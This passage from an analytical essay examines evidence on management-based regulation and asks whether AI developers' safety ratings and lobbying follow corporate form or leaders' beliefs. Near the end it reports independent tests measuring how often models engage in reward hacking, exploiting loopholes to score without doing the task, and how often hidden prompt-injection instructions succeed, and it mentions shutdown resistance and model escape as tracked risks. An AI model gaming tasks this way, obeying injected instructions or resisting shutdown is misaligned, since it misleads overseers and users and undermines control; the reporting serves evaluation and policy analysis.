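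Another weakness is that all these figures come from the plants' own reports. A plant that used less than a set amount of a chemical did not have to report it, so its remaining releases dropped out of the data. EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, a progress report on the research grant behind Bennear's study, describes a companion paper which found that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may have been releases that plants no longer had to report. Comparing states removes some of this error, because the federal reporting thresholds applied everywhere, but a planning law may have given plants an extra reason to drop below them.

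A Brandeis University working paper, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, found that state programmes that made pollution prevention cheaper led to significant reductions. Programmes that strengthened monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports.

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied American facilities under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had promised the Environmental Protection Agency that they would police themselves. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if inspectors watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Facilities with poor compliance records, which had the most to correct, were less likely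 to keep it.

The leading AI developers first published their safety frameworks voluntarily, which is a good sign on this evidence. But they have faced nothing like the heavy inspection that was associated with companies keeping their promises in Short and Toffel's data.

Coglianese and Nash found a mixed record elsewhere too. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those that had adopted formal environmental management systems because their customers demanded it reported more progress than others on energy, recycling and spills, but did not differ significantly on other measures. About 300 metal-finishing firms that joined a voluntary federal programme polluted less than in 1992, but many of the improvements came before the programme began in 1998. Coglianese and Nash conclude that such strategies deserve a place in environmental policy but are too unreliable to be its mainstay.

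When a company with a good plan performs well, the cause may be the plan or the people behind it. Robert Kagan's study of pulp and paper mills in four countries sorted managers into types ranging from "true believers" to "environmental laggards", and found that committed managers ran cleaner mills. If commitment causes both the good plan and the clean mill, forcing an uncommitted company to write a plan will change little, and the attitudes of those in charge will matter as much as they did before the rule.

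### The same standards at different mines

Rules about management also have to work at every level of the company. Gunningham and Sinclair (2009), in *Organizational Trust and the Limits of Management-Based Regulation*, visited 13 Australian mines belonging to two companies and interviewed 151 managers and workers. One company, which they call Minerals Inc, had imposed demanding safety standards on all its mines about seven years earlier, with regular audits. Its safety record improved overall, and some mines won awards.

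Gunningham and Sinclair ranked five of one company's mines by injuries and audit results over five years. The worst performed twice as badly as the best. All five had the same board and standards, so neither corporate form nor the company's rules can explain the gap.

At the three low-ranked mines, workers deeply distrusted management. Some kept quiet about incidents because they feared they would "get nailed for something". Others ignored safety procedures because they thought the company had written them to protect managers. Distrust was much lower at the two high-ranked mines.

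The safety system was also weak among junior managers. Each underground crew worked under a deputy, who had usually been promoted from the ranks and spent the day with the crew, out of sight of senior staff. Several deputies said a supervisor had humiliated them for putting safety ahead of production, and one said he would not let that happen again. Middle managers often saw the safety system as paperwork that got in the way of their real job.

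Five mines are a small sample, and the link may run both ways, since frequent accidents give workers good reason to distrust managers. But the pattern also appeared at the Beaconsfield gold mine in Tasmania, where investigators of the 2006 collapse found that mistrust had undermined safety reporting before the accident, as Gunningham and Sinclair recount in *A Cluster of Mistrust*. *Managing Mining Hazards*, which draws on more than 150 interviews in the industry, concludes that audits and reporting systems work fully only when backed by trust and commitment.

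AI companies also depend on junior staff to report bad news. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose an argument over a launch date may describe the next strange test result more mildly. The confidential reporting channels in the framework laws should help, but they are of little use to staff who doubt that anyone will act on their reports.

### Compliance on paper

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, explained how a company can satisfy a law without doing much about the problem behind it. Her main case was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without detailing what employers had to do. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) describes how employers responded by creating equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which showed courts and the public that they took the law seriously. Some of these measures also changed who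 got hired and promoted, but an employer could adopt them while its managers went on hiring and promoting as before.

Edelman's later work added a second step, in which judges began to treat the existence of such structures as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. In 1998, for example, the Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if the employee had failed to use a reasonable complaints procedure. By then, companies had partly shaped the law that governed them.

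Some of these structures did have an effect. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity measures at 708 American workplaces in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006). Diversity training and diversity ratings for managers did least to bring women and Black men into management. Making particular people responsible for the results, through a task force or a dedicated member of staff, did most. The workplaces chose their own measures, so the most willing employers may have chosen the strongest ones. Still, the finding suggests that it matters a good deal whether a safety framework names someone responsible for it.

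Safety frameworks began as a company practice and are now part of the law. Edelman's second step could follow if a judge who cannot assess a developer's tests accepts its framework as proof of reasonable care. SB 53 partly guards against this, because it requires developers to follow their frameworks as well as publish them.

### How developers have revised their frameworks

An AI developer can change its plan when following it becomes expensive, an option that Coglianese and Lazer's example leaves out. For the developer with the failed test, waiting would cost $400 million. If it released the model in breach of its framework and a court counted 100 violations of SB 53, the penalty would be at most $100 million. If it raised the limit first, it would face no penalty. The act therefore restrains the developer mainly through the developer's concern about its reputation, later lawsuits or the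 danger itself. Companies can differ on all three, so their internal aims still affect how much the act restrains them.

The leading developers have loosened their frameworks. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on a review by the Future of Life Institute. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, and accused them of "moving the goalposts". The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, so it is not neutral, but the companies' own documents support much of the charge.

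Anthropic made the largest change. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place for a more dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy instead relies on published safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and published Risk Reports. The argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops, the less careful ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any developer in a close race could make it at any time.

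In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to let the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to check first that any such change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to announce it. The company also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but in September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and resistance to shutdown to the risks it covers.

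Meta's February 2025 framework counts a model as a critical risk only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival released an equally capable model, Meta's model could therefore fall out of the category, even though the danger to the public would be no smaller.

All four companies, despite their different corporate forms (a mission trust, a nonprofit parent, a listed parent and a controlling founder), adopted frameworks whose strictness depends on what competitors do. This is good evidence that competition can outweigh corporate form. Anthropic's case is especially strong evidence because earlier versions of its policy required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. Either the trustees accepted the argument for the change, or their objections did not stop it.

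The comparison has limits. Anthropic had promised the most, so it had the most to withdraw, and a loosened policy may still be stricter in practice than a rival's. xAI is not among the four, but it published its framework later and had fewer commitments to weaken.

SB 53 did not prevent the largest revision, Anthropic's new policy, which took effect almost eight weeks after the law did. Like New York's and Illinois's acts, SB 53 lets a developer loosen its framework as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. In Europe, the Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

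A legal duty to keep promises may even encourage developers to promise less, just as a duty to fix problems discourages a company from looking for them. Anthropic's timing fits this idea, but OpenAI and Google made their changes before California passed its law, so competition is a simpler explanation for all the changes. The publication rule does make quiet revisions harder, and WBUR's complaint was partly that the companies had backed away quietly.

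### Inspection, audits and minimum content

Supporters of these rules can reply that goodwill matters less when someone competent checks a company's work. California has required almost every employer to have an injury prevention programme since 1991, and John Mendeloff and colleagues evaluated the requirement for the RAND Corporation in 2012. When inspectors cited an employer for failing to train workers, investigate injuries or remove hazards, injuries at that workplace fell by more than 20% over the next two years. Inspectors did this in only about 5% of inspections. Far more often, they cited an employer just for having no written programme. These citations carried an average fine of about $150 and did not noticeably reduce injuries.

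The employers in the RAND study had not volunteered, and those that improved had broken the rule. An inspector who checks substance can therefore get results from a company that lacks good faith. Some of the improvement may have happened anyway, because inspectors often arrive after an unusually bad year. Coglianese and Nash describe similar evidence from Boston. After the Environmental Protection Agency set a goal for cleaning up the Charles River, water quality improved a great deal, and Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson gave much of the credit to the inspections and enforcement that came with the goal.

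Outside auditors can extend a small regulator's reach, but only if they have no reason to please the company. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

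Illinois's audit rule for AI developers includes only part of this design. It bars obvious conflicts of interest, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be rehired. Coglianese and Lazer point out that a regulator who relies on private auditors has to watch both the company and the auditor.

Regulators can also depend less on goodwill by setting minimum requirements for what company plans and procedures must contain. Massachusetts asked factories only for a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using fewer toxic chemicals, which is hard for an inspector to enforce. The federal rule on chemical accidents lists what a plant's written procedures must cover, including start-up, normal operation, emergency shutdown and the consequences of deviating from the procedures. It also requires refresher training at least every three years. In the meat industry,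 limits on salmonella gave inspectors a standard to test plants against, regardless of what a plant had written in its plan, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2001 that the Department of Agriculture had exceeded its authority in setting the limits.

Too much detail in these rules would remove the flexibility that makes them attractive, and tough enforcement can damage the cooperation they need. After a mining disaster, inspectors in New South Wales switched from advising and persuading companies to deterring them. In *Regulation and the role of trust* (2009), Gunningham and Sinclair conclude that advice and persuasion could leave inspectors too close to the industry, but that deterrence could be just as counterproductive. Short and Toffel's results suggest a way to combine the two approaches, since the facilities that kept their promises were closely monitored but had not made those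 promises under threat.

The most direct remedy for weakened frameworks would be to require developers to get approval before loosening them. Canada required fish processors to have their plans approved in advance. The United States did not, and Coglianese and Lazer think this was because American regulators had too few staff for so many sites. The US rule on chemical accidents covers more than 15,000 facilities, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a regulator could read every framework and every proposed change. It would need staff who could tell a good capability test from a poor one. It would also have to answer quickly, because a developer could not improve an outdated framework while waiting for permission, unless the law let it tighten one without asking.

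## Whether AI safety ratings follow corporate form or leaders' beliefs

Several private groups already read the developers' frameworks and other documents, and some publish scores. The two PBCs, Anthropic and OpenAI, come first in the best-known ranking. Their corporate form could explain this, but so could their leaders' unusually early worry about AI, and the ratings are little help in deciding between the two explanations.

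### How the raters work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) uses evidence on nine companies that the institute's staff collected up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from company documents, news reports and public safety benchmarks, and the rest from a 35-question survey that five companies answered. The staff sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

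Seven outside experts then gave each company a single letter grade for each domain in their field, deciding for themselves how much weight each indicator deserved. The institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the graders' scores within each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores. It admits that it could not verify what companies reported, and that it is hard to tell whether a company that discloses little also does little on safety.

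SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, scores only companies' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from older safety-critical industries. The scores ran from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. SaferAI's ratings of July 2025 gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. These ratings do not independently support the institute's ranking, because the institute's graders use SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

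In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept eight promises to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 52%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, though some of them may guard their weights well, since the researchers could count only what companies had disclosed. xAI has no score because it never made the promises.

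Corporate form predicts very little about a developer's score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which is designed to measure disclosure. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT award up to 100 points for what a developer publishes about matters such as its training data, computing power and monitoring after release. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition and xAI 14, while Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon landed in the middle. IBM is an ordinary listed corporation without a trust, a nonprofit parent or a controlling founder. It sells mainly to businesses, which may ask for more documentation.

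### The ranking and the odds

The table sets the institute's scores beside each company's form in June 2026, before Anthropic's listing.

| Place | Company | Score | Grade | Governance grade | Corporate form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | PBC with a mission trust |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | PBC under a nonprofit parent |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C- | Unit of a listed group |
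| 4 | Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | Listed, founder-controlled |
| 5 | Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | Ordinary company, China |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | Unit of a listed group, China |
| 7 | xAI | 0.65 | F | F | Part of SpaceX, founder-controlled |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | Ordinary company, China |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Ordinary company, France |

The index ranks Z.ai fifth and DeepSeek eighth, but some press reports give a different order. An AFP story carried by NDTV put DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, though it also placed DeepSeek just behind xAI in seventh.

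If corporate form had nothing to do with the score, and every order of the nine companies were equally likely, the two PBCs would take the top two places with a probability of 2/9 × 1/8 = 1/36, or about 2.8%. That is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

Including the four foreign companies makes this result look stronger than it is. None of them had published a safety framework, and the institute says that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment. Mistral told AFP that the method does not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. It is fairer to compare only the five American companies, where the chance of this result is 2/5 × 1/4, or 1 in 10. That is the smallest figure any ranking of five companies with two PBCs could produce. Getting below 5% would take at least seven comparable companies.

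Even a small probability rules out only luck. Other traits fit the ranking as well as PBC status does, or better:

| Trait that the top companies share | Companies | Chance among all nine | Chance among the five American companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBC status | Anthropic, OpenAI | 1 in 36 | 1 in 10 |
| Chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk | The same two and Google DeepMind | 1 in 84 | 1 in 10 |
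| Answered the institute's survey | The same three, Meta and Z.ai | 1 in 126 | 1 in 5 |

The statement, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Such odds prove little about causes, as the survey row shows. Answering the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators, and the answers count as evidence for others, so respondents had an advantage that may have little to do with safety. It is also usually possible to find some trait that fits a ranking after seeing it.

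The two PBCs share more than their legal status. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, so the companies have some ideas and habits in common. They are also the only two of the five that do not belong to a group with large businesses outside AI.

### Graders and the structure indicator

The seven graders may provide much less information than seven independent graders would. If their errors were independent, averaging their grades would cut the typical error by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of seven. If the errors of any two graders have a correlation of ρ, the seven grades carry as much information as 7/(1 + 6ρ) independent ones, or 1.75 at ρ = 0.5. Nobody outside the institute can estimate ρ because individual grades are confidential, but it is probably well above zero, since the graders read the same file and several have long warned about extreme risks.

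David Krueger, one of the seven graders, initiated the extinction statement that three of the chief executives signed, but he was not lenient. In the Future of Life Institute's summary, he calls the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous". Another grader, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, an advocacy group that filed a court brief against OpenAI's conversion in December 2024. If her view of corporate form affected her marks, it probably lowered OpenAI's. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, but this has not helped xAI's ratings.

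A more direct problem is that one of the four governance indicators, "Company Structure & Mandate", scores corporate form itself, so using it to show that form leads to safety would be circular. The governance domain can be removed as a whole, but the indicator can't be removed on its own because the graders marked whole domains.

The institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, so their scores have to be inferred. It evidently rounds down, since Anthropic's 2.66 counts as a C+ although it is closer to a B- (2.7). OpenAI's overall score is 2.28, so its six domain scores must add up to 6 × 2.28, or 13.68. Its C in governance means a score from 2.0 to just under 2.3, so its other five domains average between 2.28 and 2.34.

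| Company | All six domains | Without governance | Without governance and safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 2.53–2.59 | 2.42–2.57 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 2.28–2.34 | 2.17–2.35 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 2.01–2.07 | 1.94–2.09 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 1.24–1.32 | 1.06–1.23 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64–0.78 | 0.48–0.73 |

The last column also leaves out safety frameworks, because graders criticised companies there for matters close to corporate form, such as Meta's board having no power over model releases. The order of the five companies does not change in either column, so the structure indicator does not explain the PBCs' ranks. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI shrinks from 0.38 to between 0.2 and 0.3 when governance is left out.

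OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is small however one calculates it. The two received the same letter grade in risk assessment, current harms and information sharing, and OpenAI was one grade step higher in each of the other three categories. If a few graders had marked those three differently, the PBCs would have come first and third. If the companies were ranked at random, the chance of the PBCs doing at least that well would be 1 in 18 among all nine companies and 1 in 5 among the American ones.

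The graders received a description of each company's formal structure. Anthropic's entry repeated the previous year's text, which said a trust would eventually choose most of the board. It did not mention that one of the trust's directors had resigned in May, leaving the trust without its board majority.

For the index, staff at the Future of Life Institute also scored each company's whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy covers breaches of the safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4, Meta 4.7 and xAI 1.0. On paper, then, Google's policy is as good as those of the PBCs. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs, while Google and Meta gave most of the details only in the survey. Mission-bound companies may be more willing to show outsiders their rules, even if those rules are no better.

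All these ratings depend heavily on documents, but Gray Swan, a safety start-up, tests the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports its first results. One test measured reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. The best, from OpenAI, did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Another test measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers who had 15 tries succeeded against them in fewer than 3% of cases, and Anthropic's models did almost as well.

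The PBCs led clearly on one test and Google led narrowly on the other. Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's strongest model, which makes the first comparison somewhat unfair. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's foundation. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but a test run by somebody without a connection to OpenAI would be more convincing.

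### What changed between editions

A company whose score changes while its corporate form stays the same, or whose form changes while its leaders stay, gives better evidence than a single ranking. The scores in the first two columns come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change of form in that time |
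|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | None |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | Became a PBC, October 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | None |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | None |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | Joined SpaceX, February 2026 |

OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 after its conversion, just enough to lower its grade from C+ to C. This drop is almost no evidence that the conversion mattered. If one of seven graders lowered OpenAI by a full letter in one of the six domains, its overall score would fall by 1/(7 × 6), or about 0.02. The panel also gained a new member between the two editions, and the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

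The Future of Life Institute had already recorded OpenAI's conversion in the evidence for the winter edition. OpenAI's score rose by 0.21 in that edition, while Google DeepMind's rose by 0.32 with no change of corporate form. OpenAI's governance grade later fell from C+ to C, but the entry on its structure was the same in both editions. New evidence on how OpenAI treats dissent may explain the lower grade. The company had dismissed an executive who opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, though it gave sexual discrimination as the reason for the dismissal.

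Meta rose from sixth place to fourth while Mark Zuckerberg's control did not change, but the people under him did. Alexandr Wang, who had written about AI helping terrorists to make biological weapons, took charge of Meta's AI work in 2025. Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist and a prominent sceptic of extinction risk, left that November. The graders noticed a change of attitude after the reshuffle, and Meta gained in four of the six domains, although its current harms grade dropped from D+ to D-. This supports the view that leaders matter more than form. Form still mattered, because Zuckerberg's control would have let him reverse the company's position just as easily.

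Law is another possible cause of Meta's gain. Meta published a fuller framework as American and European deadlines approached, and it was drawing up the employee reporting channels that SB 53 requires. If the law alone explained the gain, xAI should have gained too, but it fell from fourth place to seventh.

xAI's rating probably fell partly because the company disclosed less. For the first time, it did not answer the survey. Its largest drops since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) summary were in governance, from D to F, and information sharing, from C to D, both of which depend on what a company tells outsiders. But the graders also criticised its conduct, including the absence of any evidence of a meaningful safety team. The change of corporate form is an unlikely explanation, because Musk controlled xAI both before and after SpaceX bought it.

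Under the enforced-minimum model, companies should become more alike once a law binds. Instead, the gap between the highest and lowest ratings among the five American companies grew from 1.57 points to 2.01. By June 2026, SB 53 had been in force for only five months, and it requires much less than the graders do, so the wider gap is more evidence of how little the law bound companies than of what a strict law would do.

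### What the leaders believed

The index records what the leaders of each company have said about AI risk. Anthropic's Dario Amodei put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at roughly 25%. Sam Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely, sort of lead to the end of the world", but in 2025 he wrote that the arrival of superhuman AI would feel "impressive but manageable". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants governments to take AI risks as seriously as climate change, while Sundar Pichai, his superior at Google, said in 2025 that "the biggest risk could be missing out". Zuckerberg called deception by AI systems a longer-term, theoretical risk. Musk has warned about AI since 2014 and has put the chance that it "goes bad" at 10% to 20%.

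Beliefs like these can lead to both a corporate form and a good score. OpenAI's founders chose a nonprofit because they wanted to build AI while "remaining unencumbered by profit incentives". Anthropic's founders, who shared many of the same fears, designed a trust. People with such fears would also hire safety researchers, test their models and publish the results under any corporate form, and graders reward those practices. The trust might therefore add nothing to Anthropic's score.

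The best way to check would be to find companies that have the belief without the form, or the form without the belief.

| | Mission-bound form | Other form |
|---|---|---|
| Leader has warned of catastrophe | Anthropic 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 | Google DeepMind 2.01, xAI 0.65 |
| Leader has played down the danger | None | Meta 1.32 |

At face value, these scores suggest that form matters more than leaders' beliefs. Google DeepMind and xAI average 1.33, almost exactly Meta's score, so a worried leader seems to add nothing, while the mission-bound companies average 2.47. But this result depends on treating Musk's worry as sincere. If he is judged instead by the company he runs, xAI moves to the bottom row, and Google DeepMind is the only company left with the belief but not the form. A worried leader is then worth about 1.0 points (2.01 against an average of 0.99), and a mission-bound form adds about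 0.5. Both calculations rest on only five companies.

Leaders' statements are also a poor guide to their conduct. The graders found that reassuring statements at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' conduct. Anthropic's warnings grew sharper while it withdrew its promise to pause on its own. Leaders' statements have since become even less useful for telling companies apart. In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk endorsed him or parts of his proposal. Their companies' scores two months earlier had ranged from 0.65 to 2.28.

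Google DeepMind is probably the best evidence. Its leaders also worried about AI safety and asked for an independent legal structure. Google refused, but DeepMind still scored within 0.3 of OpenAI, which suggests that a laboratory with concerned leaders can come close to a mission-bound one without the corporate form. However, the graders' main complaint was that Google's political activity does not match what Hassabis says. Hassabis does not control Google, whereas Amodei and his co-founders have a large say in Anthropic. Corporate form may therefore matter mainly because it determines which people's beliefs guide the company.

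Anthropic's listing will provide a rough test, because it gave the founders their special voting share while the company's leaders stayed the same. If its scores hold up over the next few editions, beliefs will look like the better explanation. If they fall, form will look more important, unless the drop was caused by pressure from the new public shareholders, who have very few votes but can sell their shares.

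## What developers lobbied for and published before rules applied

A company chooses what it writes to legislators, whereas graders may misjudge it. If a trust or a nonprofit parent makes managers want stricter rules, Anthropic and OpenAI should have asked legislators for similar things, and for different things from Google, Meta and xAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI have often taken opposite sides since 2024.

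### Who supported which rules

California's SB 1047, the 2024 forerunner of SB 53, would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm and let the state sue those that failed to do so. Governor Newsom vetoed it that September. The table compares the companies' positions on SB 1047 and three measures from 2025. It omits Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405 because the companies' positions on them are harder to establish.

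| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | Ten-year ban on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it | Endorsed it before it passed | Signed all of it | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Opposed | Did not endorse it; wanted compliance with federal or EU arrangements to count instead | Signed all of it | Wanted federal rules to override state ones |
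| Google | Opposed | Did not endorse it; trade groups it belongs to opposed it | Signed all of it | Lobbyists acting for it supported the ban |
| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once Newsom had signed it | Refused | Lobbyists acting for it supported the ban |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No prominent position | Signed only the safety and security chapter | No prominent position, but sued Colorado over its AI law in 2026 |

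OpenAI's positions are much closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. In August 2024 Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI told the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that the bill would slow innovation and that Congress should regulate frontier models. Caputo notes that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley argued for self-regulation, and that Newsom based his veto partly on such claims. OpenAI, then controlled by a nonprofit with a duty to benefit humanity, may therefore have helped defeat the strictest frontier AI bill that an American legislature had passed.

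OpenAI and Anthropic still disagreed after OpenAI became a PBC. Wired reported in April 2026 that OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it. In the liability model, such a bill would bring θ, the share of the harm a company expects to pay for, close to zero for the worst accidents.

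The two founder-controlled companies also disagreed. Musk supported SB 1047 a few months after xAI gave up its benefit corporation status, while Zuckerberg's Meta lobbied against the bill. Founder control does not seem to lead companies consistently to support or oppose regulation.

Companies with different structures also agreed on some rules. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral all signed the whole EU Code, though Google complained that the Code might slow AI in Europe. The Act would bind developers whether or not they signed. Meta argued that the Code went further than the Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI objected to some chapters, especially the one on copyright.

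Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark criticised the first version of New York's RAISE Act in June 2025 as too broad and possibly hard on small companies. Governor Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing to narrow it. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it, though both still wanted a federal law.

Developers tended to support weaker bills. Meta, which Zuckerberg controlled throughout, opposed SB 1047 and then praised SB 53, which had no comparable liability provision. Organisations that don't sell AI models also change their positions when a bill changes. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed the June 2026 draft of what became the FRONTIER Act because it overrode too much state law, and endorsed the bill after its sponsors narrowed that clause, according to Capitol Releases.

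The industry's position on the FRONTIER Act is less clear. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that groups representing industry, labour and civil society opposed the June draft. Co-sponsor Lori Trahan quoted nine organisations praising the bill, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, was not among them, according to Broadband Breakfast. Yet Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, says that large developers and safety advocates already agree on disclosure, transparency and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two sides disagree mainly about who may stop a model and whether states may go further than Congress.

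### Companies that changed their minds

In May 2023 Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. Both times he was running OpenAI and a nonprofit controlled it. By 2025 OpenAI faced more competitors, and the new administration was hostile to regulation.

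Anthropic's change is harder to judge. In June 2026 it urged Congress not to block state laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risk (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The bill would have overridden some state laws, including California's.

CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* describes a draft under which developers would test their models, publish the findings and pay independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or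 serious injuries. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model.

That last clause would have protected Anthropic from another federal order like the one it received in June. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today, and that business interests had won out over safety. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

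Anthony Cimino, who heads federal affairs at Anthropic, replied that the draft translated an existing policy proposal into legal language for a few offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He said Anthropic had consistently accepted federal override only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. The blogger thezvi quotes this reply and rejects it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then promised to revise the draft. Cimino said the new wording would make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.

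Corporate form did not prevent the shift, and it cannot explain it, because the trust had the same formal powers in June as in October. The visible pressure to strengthen the draft came from outside the company. The trustees may have objected privately, but their agreement with Anthropic gives them power over directors, and managers handle lobbying.

### Commercial explanations

Meta's commercial interest in open models explains its opposition to SB 1047 well. Meta let anyone download its Llama models, and the bill would have made developers responsible for some harms that other people caused with modified copies. But Google and OpenAI, whose leading models were closed, also opposed the bill, and Musk supported it after xAI had released the weights of its first Grok model. Only Anthropic and Meta fit the theory that makers of closed models favour regulation and makers of open ones resist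 it.

Company size predicts positions on SB 1047 better than corporate form does. The two youngest and smallest companies, Anthropic and xAI, supported the bill, and the three larger ones opposed it. One possible reason is that a liability law threatens a small company less because it has fewer assets to lose. Anthropic's later conduct is consistent with this, since by late 2026 it was one of the most valuable companies in the world and had drafted a narrower federal bill. But with only five companies the pattern may be a coincidence, and the chief executives of Anthropic and xAI had both warned publicly about catastrophe, which could also explain their support.

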